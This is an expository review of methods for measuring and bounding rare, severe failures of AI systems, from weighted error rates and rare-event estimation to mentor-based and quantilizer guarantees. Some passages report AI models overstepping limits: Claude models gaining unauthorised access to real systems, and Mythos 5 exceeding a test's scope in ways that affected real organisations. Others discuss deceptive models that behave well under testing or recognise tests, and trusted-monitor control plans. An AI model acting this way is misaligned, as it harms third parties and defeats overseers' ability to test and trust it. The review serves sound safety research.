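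The study also found that an answer's length, clarity and completeness together predicted votes slightly better than its accuracy and harmlessness did. Elhassan and colleagues call the first three surface features, but an incomplete answer can be unsafe. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) notes that in NOHARM, a benchmark of medical consultations, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors.

### The price of weighting a test

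The most direct way to include consequences is a consequence-weighted error rate:

weighted error rate = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Here eᵢ is 1 if the reward model puts pair i in the wrong order and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is a weight for how serious that error would be. With equal weights, this is the ordinary error rate.

Weighting mistakes by their consequences makes the score much less precise. Suppose a test has 990 ordinary pairs with a weight of 1 and ten severe pairs with a weight of 1,000. The ten severe pairs then carry 91% of the total weight. A mistake on one of them raises the weighted error rate by 9.1 percentage points, slightly more than mistakes on all 990 ordinary pairs together.

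Statisticians describe this loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 10,990² / 10,000,990 ≈ 12.

With weighting, the 1,000-pair test is only about as precise as an unweighted test of 12 pairs. If the reward model gets 10% of the severe pairs and 10% of the rest wrong, the weighted error rate has a standard error of 8.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the unweighted error rate. Reducing the weighted rate's standard error to 1 point with the same mix of pairs would take about 75,000 pairs, about 750 of them severe.

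Oversampling severe cases solves much of this problem. Developers could build a test of 910 severe and 90 ordinary pairs, measure the error rate on each kind, and average the two rates with weights of 91% and 9%. The effective sample size would return to 1,000. But even if one pair in 100 is severe, finding 910 severe pairs means screening about 91,000. A keyword search or a classifier would reduce the screening work, but it would miss severe cases that look ordinary.

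Writing new cases is another option. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a benchmark of 100 core medical cases and 1,000 variants of them. A model that misunderstands a core case may fail on all its variants, so the 1,100 cases provide less evidence than 1,100 independent cases would.

Developers can also report a separate error rate for each severity band instead of one combined score. They then need to know only which mistakes are worse, not how much worse, and readers can apply their own weights. Separate rates also make the uncertainty visible. If a model makes no mistakes on ten severe pairs, its true error rate on such pairs could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

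Reporting results by type of error can also reveal improvements that an overall score mostly hides. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that check medical reasoning step by step. When the training data included examples with missing safety checks, the paper's own model caught 20.2 percentage points more of those errors, but its overall score rose by only 0.57 points.

Separate error rates may not produce a winner, because one reward model can do better on severe cases and another on ordinary ones. A hard limit settles the choice by rejecting any reward model that makes too many severe errors, such as approving lethal doses, however well it judges email drafts. It then ranks the rest by their accuracy on ordinary cases.

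A hard limit on the severe error rate depends on enough severe cases and nearly perfect labels. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 severe pairs without a mistake. If 5% of those pairs had the wrong label, a perfect reward model would appear to make 15 mistakes and fail. Experts would therefore need to check the label on every apparent severe error before rejecting a reward model.

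*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) proposes something between a weighted average and a hard limit, for language models that interpret air-traffic instructions. Each instruction has several parts, such as a callsign, a runway and an altitude. If mᵢ is 1 when the model gets part i right and 0 when it misses it, the score is

exp( Σ wᵢ log(0.00001 + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ ).

This is a weighted geometric mean, so one missed part can sharply lower the whole score. When one of five equally weighted parts is missed, the score is 0.1, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.8.

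### Where the costs come from

All of these methods need someone to judge which mistakes are severe, and weighted scores also require a judgement of how severe each mistake is. The most careful judgements come from medicine. For *First, do NOHARM*, several board-certified specialists rated each action that a doctor might take, using the World Health Organization's definitions of harm. They rated the harm of omitting a good action as well as the harm of taking a bad one. *No-Harm-Jury* reports that, by this standard, the AI systems' recommendations could cause severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases.

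In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians sorted mistaken medical decisions into five levels of harm: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. These levels don't specify how much worse one harm is than another, so a death could count as ten moderate harms or as ten thousand.

Specialists' time is expensive, so *No-Harm-Jury* uses a panel of language models to judge harm instead. Evidence from software suggests that such judgments may be unreliable. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), two language models rated the consequences of the same software-repair tasks and agreed on only 48% of them, compared with about 36% expected by chance. That gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

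The choice of judge also affected the study's conclusions. One method it tested gave more computing power to tasks with serious consequences. With one judge's labels on one set of tasks, this method did no better than choosing tasks at random, because that judge had put most of the tasks in the same class, and weights have little effect when nearly every case has the same one.

Zheng and colleagues assigned severity by rule. For each of their 6,500 test questions, they had language models insert errors into a correct chain of medical reasoning, and physicians reviewed the results. The severity score for a corrupted chain is

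0.35 × (share of steps affected) + 0.35 × (importance of the altered step) + 0.30 × (weight for the type of error),

where the importance of a step runs from 0.1 to 1. Suppose a chain has ten steps, and a lethal dose appears only in the most critical one. The first two terms add up to 0.385. An error that begins at a step of moderate importance (0.4) and affects all ten steps gets 0.49. If both are the same type of error, the lethal dose gets the lower severity score.

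A separate rule, based on disruption and the importance of the step, sorted the chains into four levels: 3,318 Critical, 3,008 Major, 157 Moderate and 17 Minor. The top two levels therefore hold 97.3% of the chains. Zheng and colleagues state that physicians did not independently rate these levels as clinical harm. Weighting the levels 4, 3, 2 and 1 would raise the Critical chains' share of the total only from 51% to 59%. Even if the error rate on Critical chains were 10 percentage points higher than on all the others, this weighting would change the overall error rate by less than one point.

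### How far rankings depend on the costs

Developers can often choose between two reward models without knowing exactly how bad each kind of error is. For models A and B in the earlier example, they only need to decide whether a severe error is more or less than about 800 times as bad as an ordinary one.

The break-even ratio also depends on how common the errors are. Zheng and colleagues trained two models of different sizes with nearly equal overall scores (86.6 and 86.4). The larger model caught 75.7% of wrong steps and accepted 95.2% of correct ones, while the smaller caught 83.0% and accepted 89.8%. About a third of the steps in the corrupted chains are wrong, so the smaller model is better there if missing an error is at least about 1.5 times as bad as raising a false alarm. If only 1% of steps were wrong, missing an error would have to be about 73 times as bad for the smaller model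 to be better.

A robustness test should therefore vary the assumed harm of each error across its full range of uncertainty. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* found the same ranking of models when the weights on the most important parts changed by 20% and when all the weights were equal, so the experts' choice of weights had not decided the ranking. But the harm from a rare disaster may be uncertain by a factor of 100 or more. A 20% change would reverse the ranking of models A and B only if the assumed ratio were already close to 800, whereas moving it from 100 to 10,000 would reverse it.

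## How can failures too rare to appear in a test be estimated?

Some failures of a trained policy are too rare to appear in any practical test, so researchers have begun to estimate their probability in other ways, including by analyzing the model's internal workings.

### What a clean test can rule out

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million at this confidence level takes about three million trials without a failure. A system that fails at that rate would fail about a thousand times in a billion uses.

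Measuring a failure rate takes far more trials than ruling it out. An estimate based on k failures has a relative error of about 1/√k, so estimating the rate to within 10% takes about 100 failures. At a rate of one in a million, that requires about 100 million trials.

The 3/n limit assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. The limit also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, which is harder to arrange. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four cases, or one in 120 million. But three of the four came from about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, or one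 in 47,000. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. Neither rate is much help in predicting how often such failures would happen in a different setting.

A failure that is rare overall can be common in one setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked the model Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. If one use in 100,000 resembled this test and the model never failed elsewhere, the overall failure rate would be about two in a million. A random sample would then need about 1.4 million uses to have a 95% chance of containing a failure.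 Testing the right setting directly takes far fewer runs, but testers have to think of that setting first.

### Low-probability estimation

The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without having to find an input that causes one. Let M be the model, D a distribution of inputs, and C a detector that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate

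Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 ways at once, and each of these depends on a different internal feature that is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophic output is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Sampling could never measure a probability that small, but someone who understood the network's structure could calculate it.

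Differences between tiny probabilities matter because the inputs may change. If a failure has a probability of one in a billion in testing, and attackers or new uses make the triggering inputs a million times as common, its probability rises to one in a thousand. If the initial probability were 10⁻²⁰, it would rise only to 10⁻¹⁴. A million test runs without a failure can't distinguish between the two systems.

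The Alignment Research Center also hopes to detect a system that behaves well in tests while waiting for a chance to do harm. Such a system would occasionally mistake a test for a real chance to do harm, so its probability of catastrophic behaviour should be far higher than a benign system's, even if both are tiny. The estimate would only need to be accurate enough to distinguish the two systems. But the approach wouldn't work if the system were waiting for an input that the testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle.

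*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reported the first such experiments on language models and compared two approaches. One of them, importance sampling, searches for inputs that trigger the output, then corrects for how much the search raised their probability. Suppose three particular tokens must appear together, each with a probability of one in a thousand, so that the combination has a probability of one in a billion. If the search raises each token's probability to one in ten, the combination appears once in a thousand samples. Each appearance is then counted as a millionth of a hit, which brings the estimate back to one in a billion. If the search never finds the combination, the estimate is zero.

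Their second approach doesn't require an input that triggers the event. It splits the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes before its output) into two uncorrelated parts, then combines parts from different inputs. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, enough to register an event with a probability of one in a billion. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may still be dependent. Both approaches beat random sampling, but importance sampling usually did better than the second approach.

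### Scoring an estimate of one in a billion

Researchers need a way to score such estimates to compare the methods that produce them. Parulekar and Liu (2026) developed a new score and a new estimator in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and tested both on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. The benchmark task is to estimate how often a small language model's top prediction is one particular token when the model reads a random string of tokens. The true probabilities lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and come from running each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of input.

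Let q be the true probability and p the estimate. Squared error gives almost no weight to the rarest events. Estimating zero for a one-in-a-billion event gives an error of 10⁻¹⁸, a million times smaller than the error for being 10% too high on a one-in-100,000 event. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, q/p − ln(q/p) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of q to p. Both this loss and the squared error between logarithms are infinite when p is zero. Because importance sampling often returns zero, Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

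The Shifted-Power Bregman loss stays finite at zero. For a single event it is

B(q, p) = ∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt,

and the score for a set of events is the average of q^(α−2−γ) × B(q, p). As in the cost mixtures of Buja and colleagues, a weight function sets how much errors count at each probability, and here the weight is greatest near zero.

The parameter α sets how much worse it is to estimate too low than too high. The table shows the loss for estimates wrong by a factor of 10, with γ and ε set to zero.

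| α | Ten times too high | Ten times too low | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 40.5 | 100 |

At α = 2 and ε = 0, the loss is the Itakura–Saito loss. The parameter γ sets how much extra weight rarer events get. At γ = 0, being wrong by a factor of 10 adds the same loss however rare the event is, while at γ = 1 it adds ten times as much loss for an event that is ten times as rare.

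The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, so it also determines how large that loss is. With the value that Parulekar and Liu used at α = 1.5, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 30 if the true probability is one in a billion and about 3,400 if it is one in 100,000. They chose this ε for convenience, and the losses depend on it, but the ranking of methods stayed the same when they varied ε across four orders of magnitude.

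For a single event, the loss is a proper scoring rule even though it penalizes errors in one direction more. Its slope in p is (p − q)(p + ε)^(−α). If a forecaster is unsure of q, the average slope is zero when p is the mean of the possible values of q. Changing α changes how steeply the loss rises on each side of that mean, but doesn't move the minimum.

The average over events is less neutral because its weights depend on q. Exact probabilities minimise it, as Parulekar and Liu point out, but a forecaster who is uncertain about q can sometimes lower the expected loss by reporting something other than the mean. Suppose q is equally likely to be 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁶, so its mean is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. With γ at zero, the best report is 10⁻⁷ at α = 1.5, the mean at α = 2, and about 10⁻⁶ at α = 3. Weights that depended on which response won distorted the preference losses in the same way.

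### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Parulekar and Liu's estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting, breaks a very unlikely event into a series of likely ones. It works on the 512 activations just before the model's final prediction.

1. Start with 2,000 sets of activations from random inputs, and score each by how far the target token trails the model's top prediction.
2. Set a threshold that the best 40% reach. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
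3. Move each copy through 900 small random steps. The steps favour activations that are typical of the inputs, and the method rejects any step that falls below the threshold.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches the point where the target token becomes the top prediction, then multiply together the shares that survived each round.

Ten rounds are enough to estimate the probability of an event that happens about once in 9,500 cases, and 23 rounds are enough for one in a billion. Each round only has to estimate a probability near 40% or higher, which is easy with 2,000 points.

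The third step relies on Parulekar and Liu's assumption that, after a standard rescaling, each coordinate of the activations independently follows a heavy-tailed bell curve. If real activations have a different tail, the product is wrong no matter how long the method runs. The method may also count activations that no text could produce.

### Why the best estimator depends on the costs

Suppose one estimator is 100 times too high on half of all events and 100 times too low on the other half, while another is always 300 times too high. At α = 1.5, the first has the lower loss, 16 compared with 31. At α = 2, the second has a much lower loss, 4.7 compared with 49, because it never estimates too low.

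Parulekar and Liu found the same reversal with real methods. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from one token to another. Recombining activations consistently gave overestimates, especially for the rarest events. At α = 1.5, splitting did better on the one- and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. At α = 2, recombination did better. Although the methods tied overall on the two-layer model at α = 1.5, their results differed greatly between types of input, as these losses for four of the eight types show.

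| Random input | Recombining activations | Splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal characters | 66 | 273 |
| Capitalised words from code | 93 | 28 |
| Code ending in a colon | 48 | 13 |
| Code starting with "if" | 48 | 7 |

An estimate about 70 times too high or too low would get a loss of 13, and one off by a factor of about 670 would get a loss of 48. A few very bad estimates can dominate these averages, but neither method is precise. Parulekar and Liu traced the worst underestimates, most of them on hexadecimal strings, to the assumption about typical activations.

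Importance sampling did much worse in Parulekar and Liu's experiments than in Wu and Hilton's, because it often returned zero and Parulekar and Liu did not adjust the estimates before scoring them. They also fixed a bug in the public code for recombination, which improved its results.

Someone deciding whether to release a medical assistant may prefer an estimate that is too high, while someone choosing which of a thousand warnings to investigate may not. For audits of catastrophic risk, Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 3 to 6 and a γ of 1 to 2. But at α = 3 and γ = 0, the loss for an overestimate never exceeds 0.5. A method that gave every failure a probability of 1 would therefore score better than one that was exactly right for 98% of events and ten times too low for the other 2%, because the second method's average loss would be 0.81. A score that penalizes underestimates this heavily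 needs a separate limit on false alarms.

The "true" probabilities are uncertain too. For an event with a one-in-a-billion probability, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four hits, so the "true" value has a relative error of about 48%. A large γ puts the most weight on these events.

### Failures with no formal test

All these results come from models with one to four layers, and Parulekar and Liu state that nobody has tested whether they hold at modern scale. The inputs are strings of independent random tokens and the event is always a single token, whereas real failures depend on coherent prompts and answers hundreds of tokens long. Parulekar and Liu describe related work that comes closer to these real conditions. Angell and colleagues (2026) alter a model's activations to make harmful answers to a fixed prompt more common, then correct for the alteration. Jones and colleagues (2025)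 use extreme value statistics to forecast how risk grows with the number of uses, based on a smaller test.

The detector C is a larger difficulty for preference learning. A computer can check whether the top prediction is a particular token, but it has no such test for whether advice reflects bad values. Developers could count every answer that the reward model scores below some threshold, as in the RePULSe experiments, but the estimate would miss any harmful answer that the reward model overrates.

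The Alignment Research Center's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model examine each action, with more time and the chance to question the stronger model. It acknowledges that the stronger model might find catastrophic actions that the weaker one could not recognise. False alarms are also a problem when failures are this rare. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless output in ten million and real failures occur once in a billion, the measured failure rate is about a hundred times too high, and 99% of the flagged outputs are harmless. Training the model to lower that rate would mostly teach it to avoid false alarms. The center hasn't made better detectors a priority because it considers estimation the harder problem, but detection may well be harder for harmful value judgements.

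### What developers can currently show

Developers of the most capable models don't yet base their safety claims on estimates of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight claims to argue that misalignment in its models poses a low risk of catastrophe. One claim is that severe misalignment across many settings is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, because of experience with earlier models and the company's own tests. Another is that the expected harm from severe misalignment confined to particular contexts is low. Anthropic lists among its limitations that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Either would undermine the 3/n calculation, because trials without failures would no longer represent real use.

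In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

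Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR says the company redacted nothing and that its feedback changed none of the conclusions.

The claim in this argument that the risk is "low" is a judgement that isn't backed by a failure rate outsiders could check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. If the risk is low mostly because current models lack the necessary capabilities, each more capable model will need a new argument that its risk is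 low.

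## What can be guaranteed when one error cannot be undone?

Some researchers have tried to prove that a learner will avoid disaster, or cause disasters only slightly more often than a trusted person would, instead of estimating how often it fails. Their guarantees all require something that preference comparisons alone don't provide, such as a mentor who answers questions during deployment.

### Learning with catastrophes

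Learning with catastrophes, a model from 2016, defines a catastrophe as an event too bad to allow even once. A learner goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what it observed and did, along with an ordinary reward between 0 and 1. During training, the learner can ask an oracle whether a transcript is catastrophic. The oracle can also judge invented transcripts, so training can start before the learner has acted in the world. In deployment there is no time to consult the oracle, and one catastrophic transcript counts as total failure.

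The aim is to earn as much reward as the best policy that never causes a catastrophe. The oracle only has to classify a lethal dose as catastrophic or not, so nobody has to decide whether it is a thousand or a million times as bad as a clumsy sentence. However, any harm that falls just short of a catastrophe counts as an ordinary loss of reward.

With unlimited use of the oracle, the learner could run through every possible environment before each episode. Whenever a run ended in catastrophe, it would add that run to its training data with a reward of −1 and start again. This process ends, but the search takes exponentially long. A practical version replaces the search with an adversary, a second model that earns reward by finding situations where the learner fails. If each new failure took twice as long to find as the last, the adversary would miss many that would eventually occur in the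 real world.

The oracle has to judge whether the learner made a catastrophically bad decision and whether its observations were plausible enough that it should have coped. A person could do this for a weak system. A more capable system might take a catastrophic action that looks harmless to people, so the oracle would have to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the learner. Estimating rare failures with the detector C involves the same difficulty.

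One objection is to the assumption that some policy avoids catastrophe in every environment. If the oracle judges only outcomes, no such policy exists, because some environment produces the bad outcome whatever the learner does. The oracle must therefore judge decisions by what the learner could have known, or the model must limit what environments can do. Another objection is that a system that accepts human correction would know enough to avoid catastrophes without special training. That may be true, but it assumes ordinary training has already produced such a system.

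### Paying to check

A later version treats the problem as a bandit, a repeated choice among K options whose payoffs the learner must discover. At each step, every option has a reward R between 0 and 1 and a probability C of catastrophe, and its net payoff is

R − C/τ.

The risk tolerance τ might be as small as 10⁻²⁰, which makes a catastrophe 10²⁰ times as bad as the most one step can earn. The learner picks an option and then either checks it, which reveals the reward and the risk but earns nothing, or deploys it for the payoff and observes nothing.

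The regret of ordinary bandit algorithms grows with the range of payoffs, which here is about 1/τ. To avoid this, the learner checks each option with probability at least C/(zτ), capped at 1, where z is the largest expected catastrophe cost allowed in one step. The learner then always checks any option whose expected cost exceeds z and never deploys it, so it can treat costs as if they never exceeded z.

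The learner doesn't know C. The theorem assumes that the learner has estimates of the right checking probabilities that are never too low and whose sum is at most H times the correct sum. It also assumes that one option never carries risk. Over T steps, both the regret and the number of checks then grow as T^(5/6), whatever τ is.

The bound is loose. With ten options, perfect estimates (H = 1) and 95% confidence, it guarantees no improvement over checking at every step until T reaches about 80 million. Past that point, the safety guarantee is very strong. At T = 100 million and τ = 10⁻²⁰, the catastrophe probabilities of all the deployed choices add up to at most about two in a trillion.

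The guarantee depends mostly on the assumption about estimates, since anyone who can supply them already knows roughly where the danger lies. An earlier variant assumes somewhat less. The learner practises on cases drawn from a guess about where catastrophes happen, and the guess must give every dangerous case at least 1/a of its true share. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100,000 and a is 100, the guess cuts the number of practice cases needed by a factor of about a million. But a guess that leaves out one kind of danger gives no protection against it. Some settings also lack the risk-free option. A self-driving car in moving traffic, for example, can't avoid harm by doing nothing.

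### Searching for failures by hand

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried the adversarial approach on a harmless stand-in for catastrophe, in a project Christiano had proposed. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, in which no character was supposed to get hurt. A classifier scored each candidate sentence and rejected those above a threshold. An injury the classifier let through counted as a catastrophe.

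The team attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. Contractors first wrote deceptive examples unaided, then GPT-3 paraphrased them, and finally contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
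| Time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The original classifier already missed so little that the last row could hardly have shown an improvement. Two misses are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.26%. Much of this reliability came from a very strict threshold, which rejected more than half of the sentences the language model proposed. Readers still liked the remaining sentences about as much as unfiltered ones. A threshold this strict might make a medical assistant less useful, since many useful answers about drugs look risky.

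Doubling the time it takes to find a failure is a real gain but far from a guarantee. At 26 minutes per failure, 100 attackers would find about 1,800 failures in an eight-hour day. The failures the contractors found later were mostly borderline cases, but when researchers on the team attacked the classifier with different tactics, they got blatant injuries past it.

On AXRP later in 2022, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" because the team had hoped for many more nines of reliability. Ziegler also linked the two kinds of measurement to two ways a deceptive model could fail. The model could wait to misbehave until it saw a clear sign that it was in deployment, which attacks try to imitate. It could also misbehave at random, but so rarely that training would probably miss it. Only a very low failure rate on ordinary inputs would rule out this second kind of failure.

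Later work has improved the tools for finding and measuring rare failures more than it has improved the assurance that they won't happen. RePULSe automated the search for answers with a low learned reward. Ziegler and colleagues had suggested multilevel splitting as a better way to measure very low failure rates, and Parulekar and Liu have since applied it, but only to tiny language models. The Mythos 5 incident showed that a frontier model can still fail often in a setting its developers did not foresee.

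### Asking for help

A learner that discovers dangers only by trying things will discover some of them too late. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the simplest case "Heaven or Hell". One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which. Any guarantee needs an extra assumption, and the paper assumes that a mentor will show the learner what to do when asked.

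Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, had already worked out the safety half of the problem. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the learner takes action a in situation x. The chance of surviving all T steps is the product of these numbers, and regret is the mentor's chance of surviving minus the learner's. The learner never sees μ. It relies on local generalisation, which means that what the mentor does in one situation x′ is nearly as safe in a similar situation x:

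|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where m(x) is the mentor's action in x and L is a constant.

This alone isn't enough. They proved that in the worst case, any learner whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough run, even if the mentor never would. In the proof, each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into many short sections, each with its own right action. Asking in one section reveals nothing about the others, so the learner has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but the risks accumulate.

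The positive result adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the standard sense. The learner occasionally asks the mentor at random and uses the answers to predict what the mentor would do. Before acting on a prediction, it looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor took the same action, and asks if it finds none. The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the danger of each one. Together they make both the total extra risk and the share of steps on which the learner asks shrink towards zero as the planned number of steps grows.

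This is a much stronger guarantee than the low-stakes bound, which allows the total shortfall to grow. It also carries over to reward. Plaut and colleagues showed that in a world with irreversible actions and no resets, the learner's total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most about T times the extra risk. Roughly, the extra risk limits the chance that the learner ends up somewhere the mentor would not have gone, and if that happens, the learner would lose at most all the remaining reward.

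However, both the extra risk and the share of steps with a question shrink slowly. After T steps, they are roughly proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. If we ignore constants and logarithms, reaching 1% takes 100 million steps when n is 1 and 10⁴⁴ steps when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues say an initial set of examples could speed this up considerably.

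The guarantee also assumes that the learner measures similarity perfectly. Two questions about a drug may differ only in whether the dose is 5 or 50 milligrams, and treating them as similar would violate that assumption where the stakes are highest. And because the guarantee is relative to the mentor, a learner whose mentor gives wrong doses will give wrong doses too.

Experiments suggest that recognising unfamiliar situations is the weak point. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests of a video-game agent that had always found a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand over to an expert when something seemed wrong, but every method of deciding when to do so had moderate success at best. Some sophisticated detectors did no better than asking at random.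 One of the two best methods ignored the situation and had a fixed chance of asking at each step, which worked only because running to the wrong place does no harm in this game.

Language models may do better, since they can follow a written instruction to be careful. Plaut also reports an experiment in which 12 models worked through 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers, and another language model scored the results. Telling the 12 models exactly when to quit raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The experiment didn't test whether a general reminder about safety would have worked as well.

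### Declining to act

A mentor is not always available. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that can either follow a policy it has already learned or abstain. Abstaining earns a reward of 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for acting is positive in the most familiar situation and changes by at most L per unit of distance from there.

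Even one careless step can make expected regret infinite. Suppose the reward for acting at distance d from familiar situations is 1 − Ld, and very unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite. Then any learner that always acts on its first step, as many standard algorithms do, has infinite expected regret. But even a cautious learner can't always succeed. If every situation is very unfamiliar, it can't safely find out whether acting would be rewarded, and no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret falls to zero.

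Between these extremes, the algorithm draws a boundary around familiar situations. Inside the boundary, the learner acts unless the evidence shows that acting does harm. Outside it, the learner always abstains. If the situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, average regret per step falls to zero.

"Safe" has a weaker meaning here than in the work with mentors. A learner that acts at distance d can lose up to Ld, and it acts at greater distances when more steps are planned, so a longer run permits larger single losses. That is acceptable for a business that can absorb them, but not for a patient who could die from one. Abstaining can also cause harm, as the severe omissions in the NOHARM medical cases showed.

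### Quantilizers

A learner can also stay close to behaviour that people already trust. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a way to do this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced it as an alternative to agents that maximise a goal without limit. A quantilizer starts from a trusted base policy, such as a record of what people do, and ranks that policy's actions by learned reward. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the base policy's relative probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the base policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

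Let b(a) be the probability of action a under the base policy and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q under the base policy. Rescaling them to add up to 1 means dividing by q, and every other action gets zero, so

Q(a) ≤ b(a)/q for every action a.

Now take any cost c(a) that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

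expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost under the base policy)/q.

If the base policy does 0.002 units of harm per answer on average, a quantilizer with q = 5% does at most 0.04 on average. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or how to measure it. Unlike the earlier density-ratio bound, which required a small reward error, it also holds however wrong the learned reward is. But it relies on the base policy being safe.

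No policy with the same protection gets a higher learned reward than a quantilizer. To guarantee that expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base policy, whichever actions turn out to be harmful, a policy can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, since that action might be the only harmful one. A quantilizer maximizes learned reward under that limit by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows.

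*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking from a heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely fine, but someone who searches hard enough for a certain kind of apple might end up choosing only among bad ones. The paper also discusses where a trusted distribution would come from. Human behaviour is an obvious candidate, but if people make a disastrous mistake once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1% could make it once in a thousand.

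Long tasks weaken the bound further. If an agent quantilizes each step separately, the factors multiply, and even a mild q of 50% allows harm to grow about a million times over 20 steps. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but it requires a base policy that produces good plans often enough for the top fraction to be useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limited optimisation for a similar reason, arguing that the limit would restrict all of an agent's planning and probably reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

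### Can developers fix failures as they appear?

Most developers have no guarantee. They fix failures as they find them, and alignment researchers disagree about whether this can work when rare errors carry most of the stakes.

The sceptics' standard example is a fire insurer whose claims follow a power law, with the probability density of a claim of size x falling as 1/x^k for some k between 1 and 2. The average claim is then infinite, even though every individual claim is finite. Suppose the insurer learns to prevent the $5 million fires that happen about once a year and the $25 million fires that happen about once a decade. This eliminates 95% of fires, but the insurer's expected loss is still infinite, and it now gets fewer warnings.

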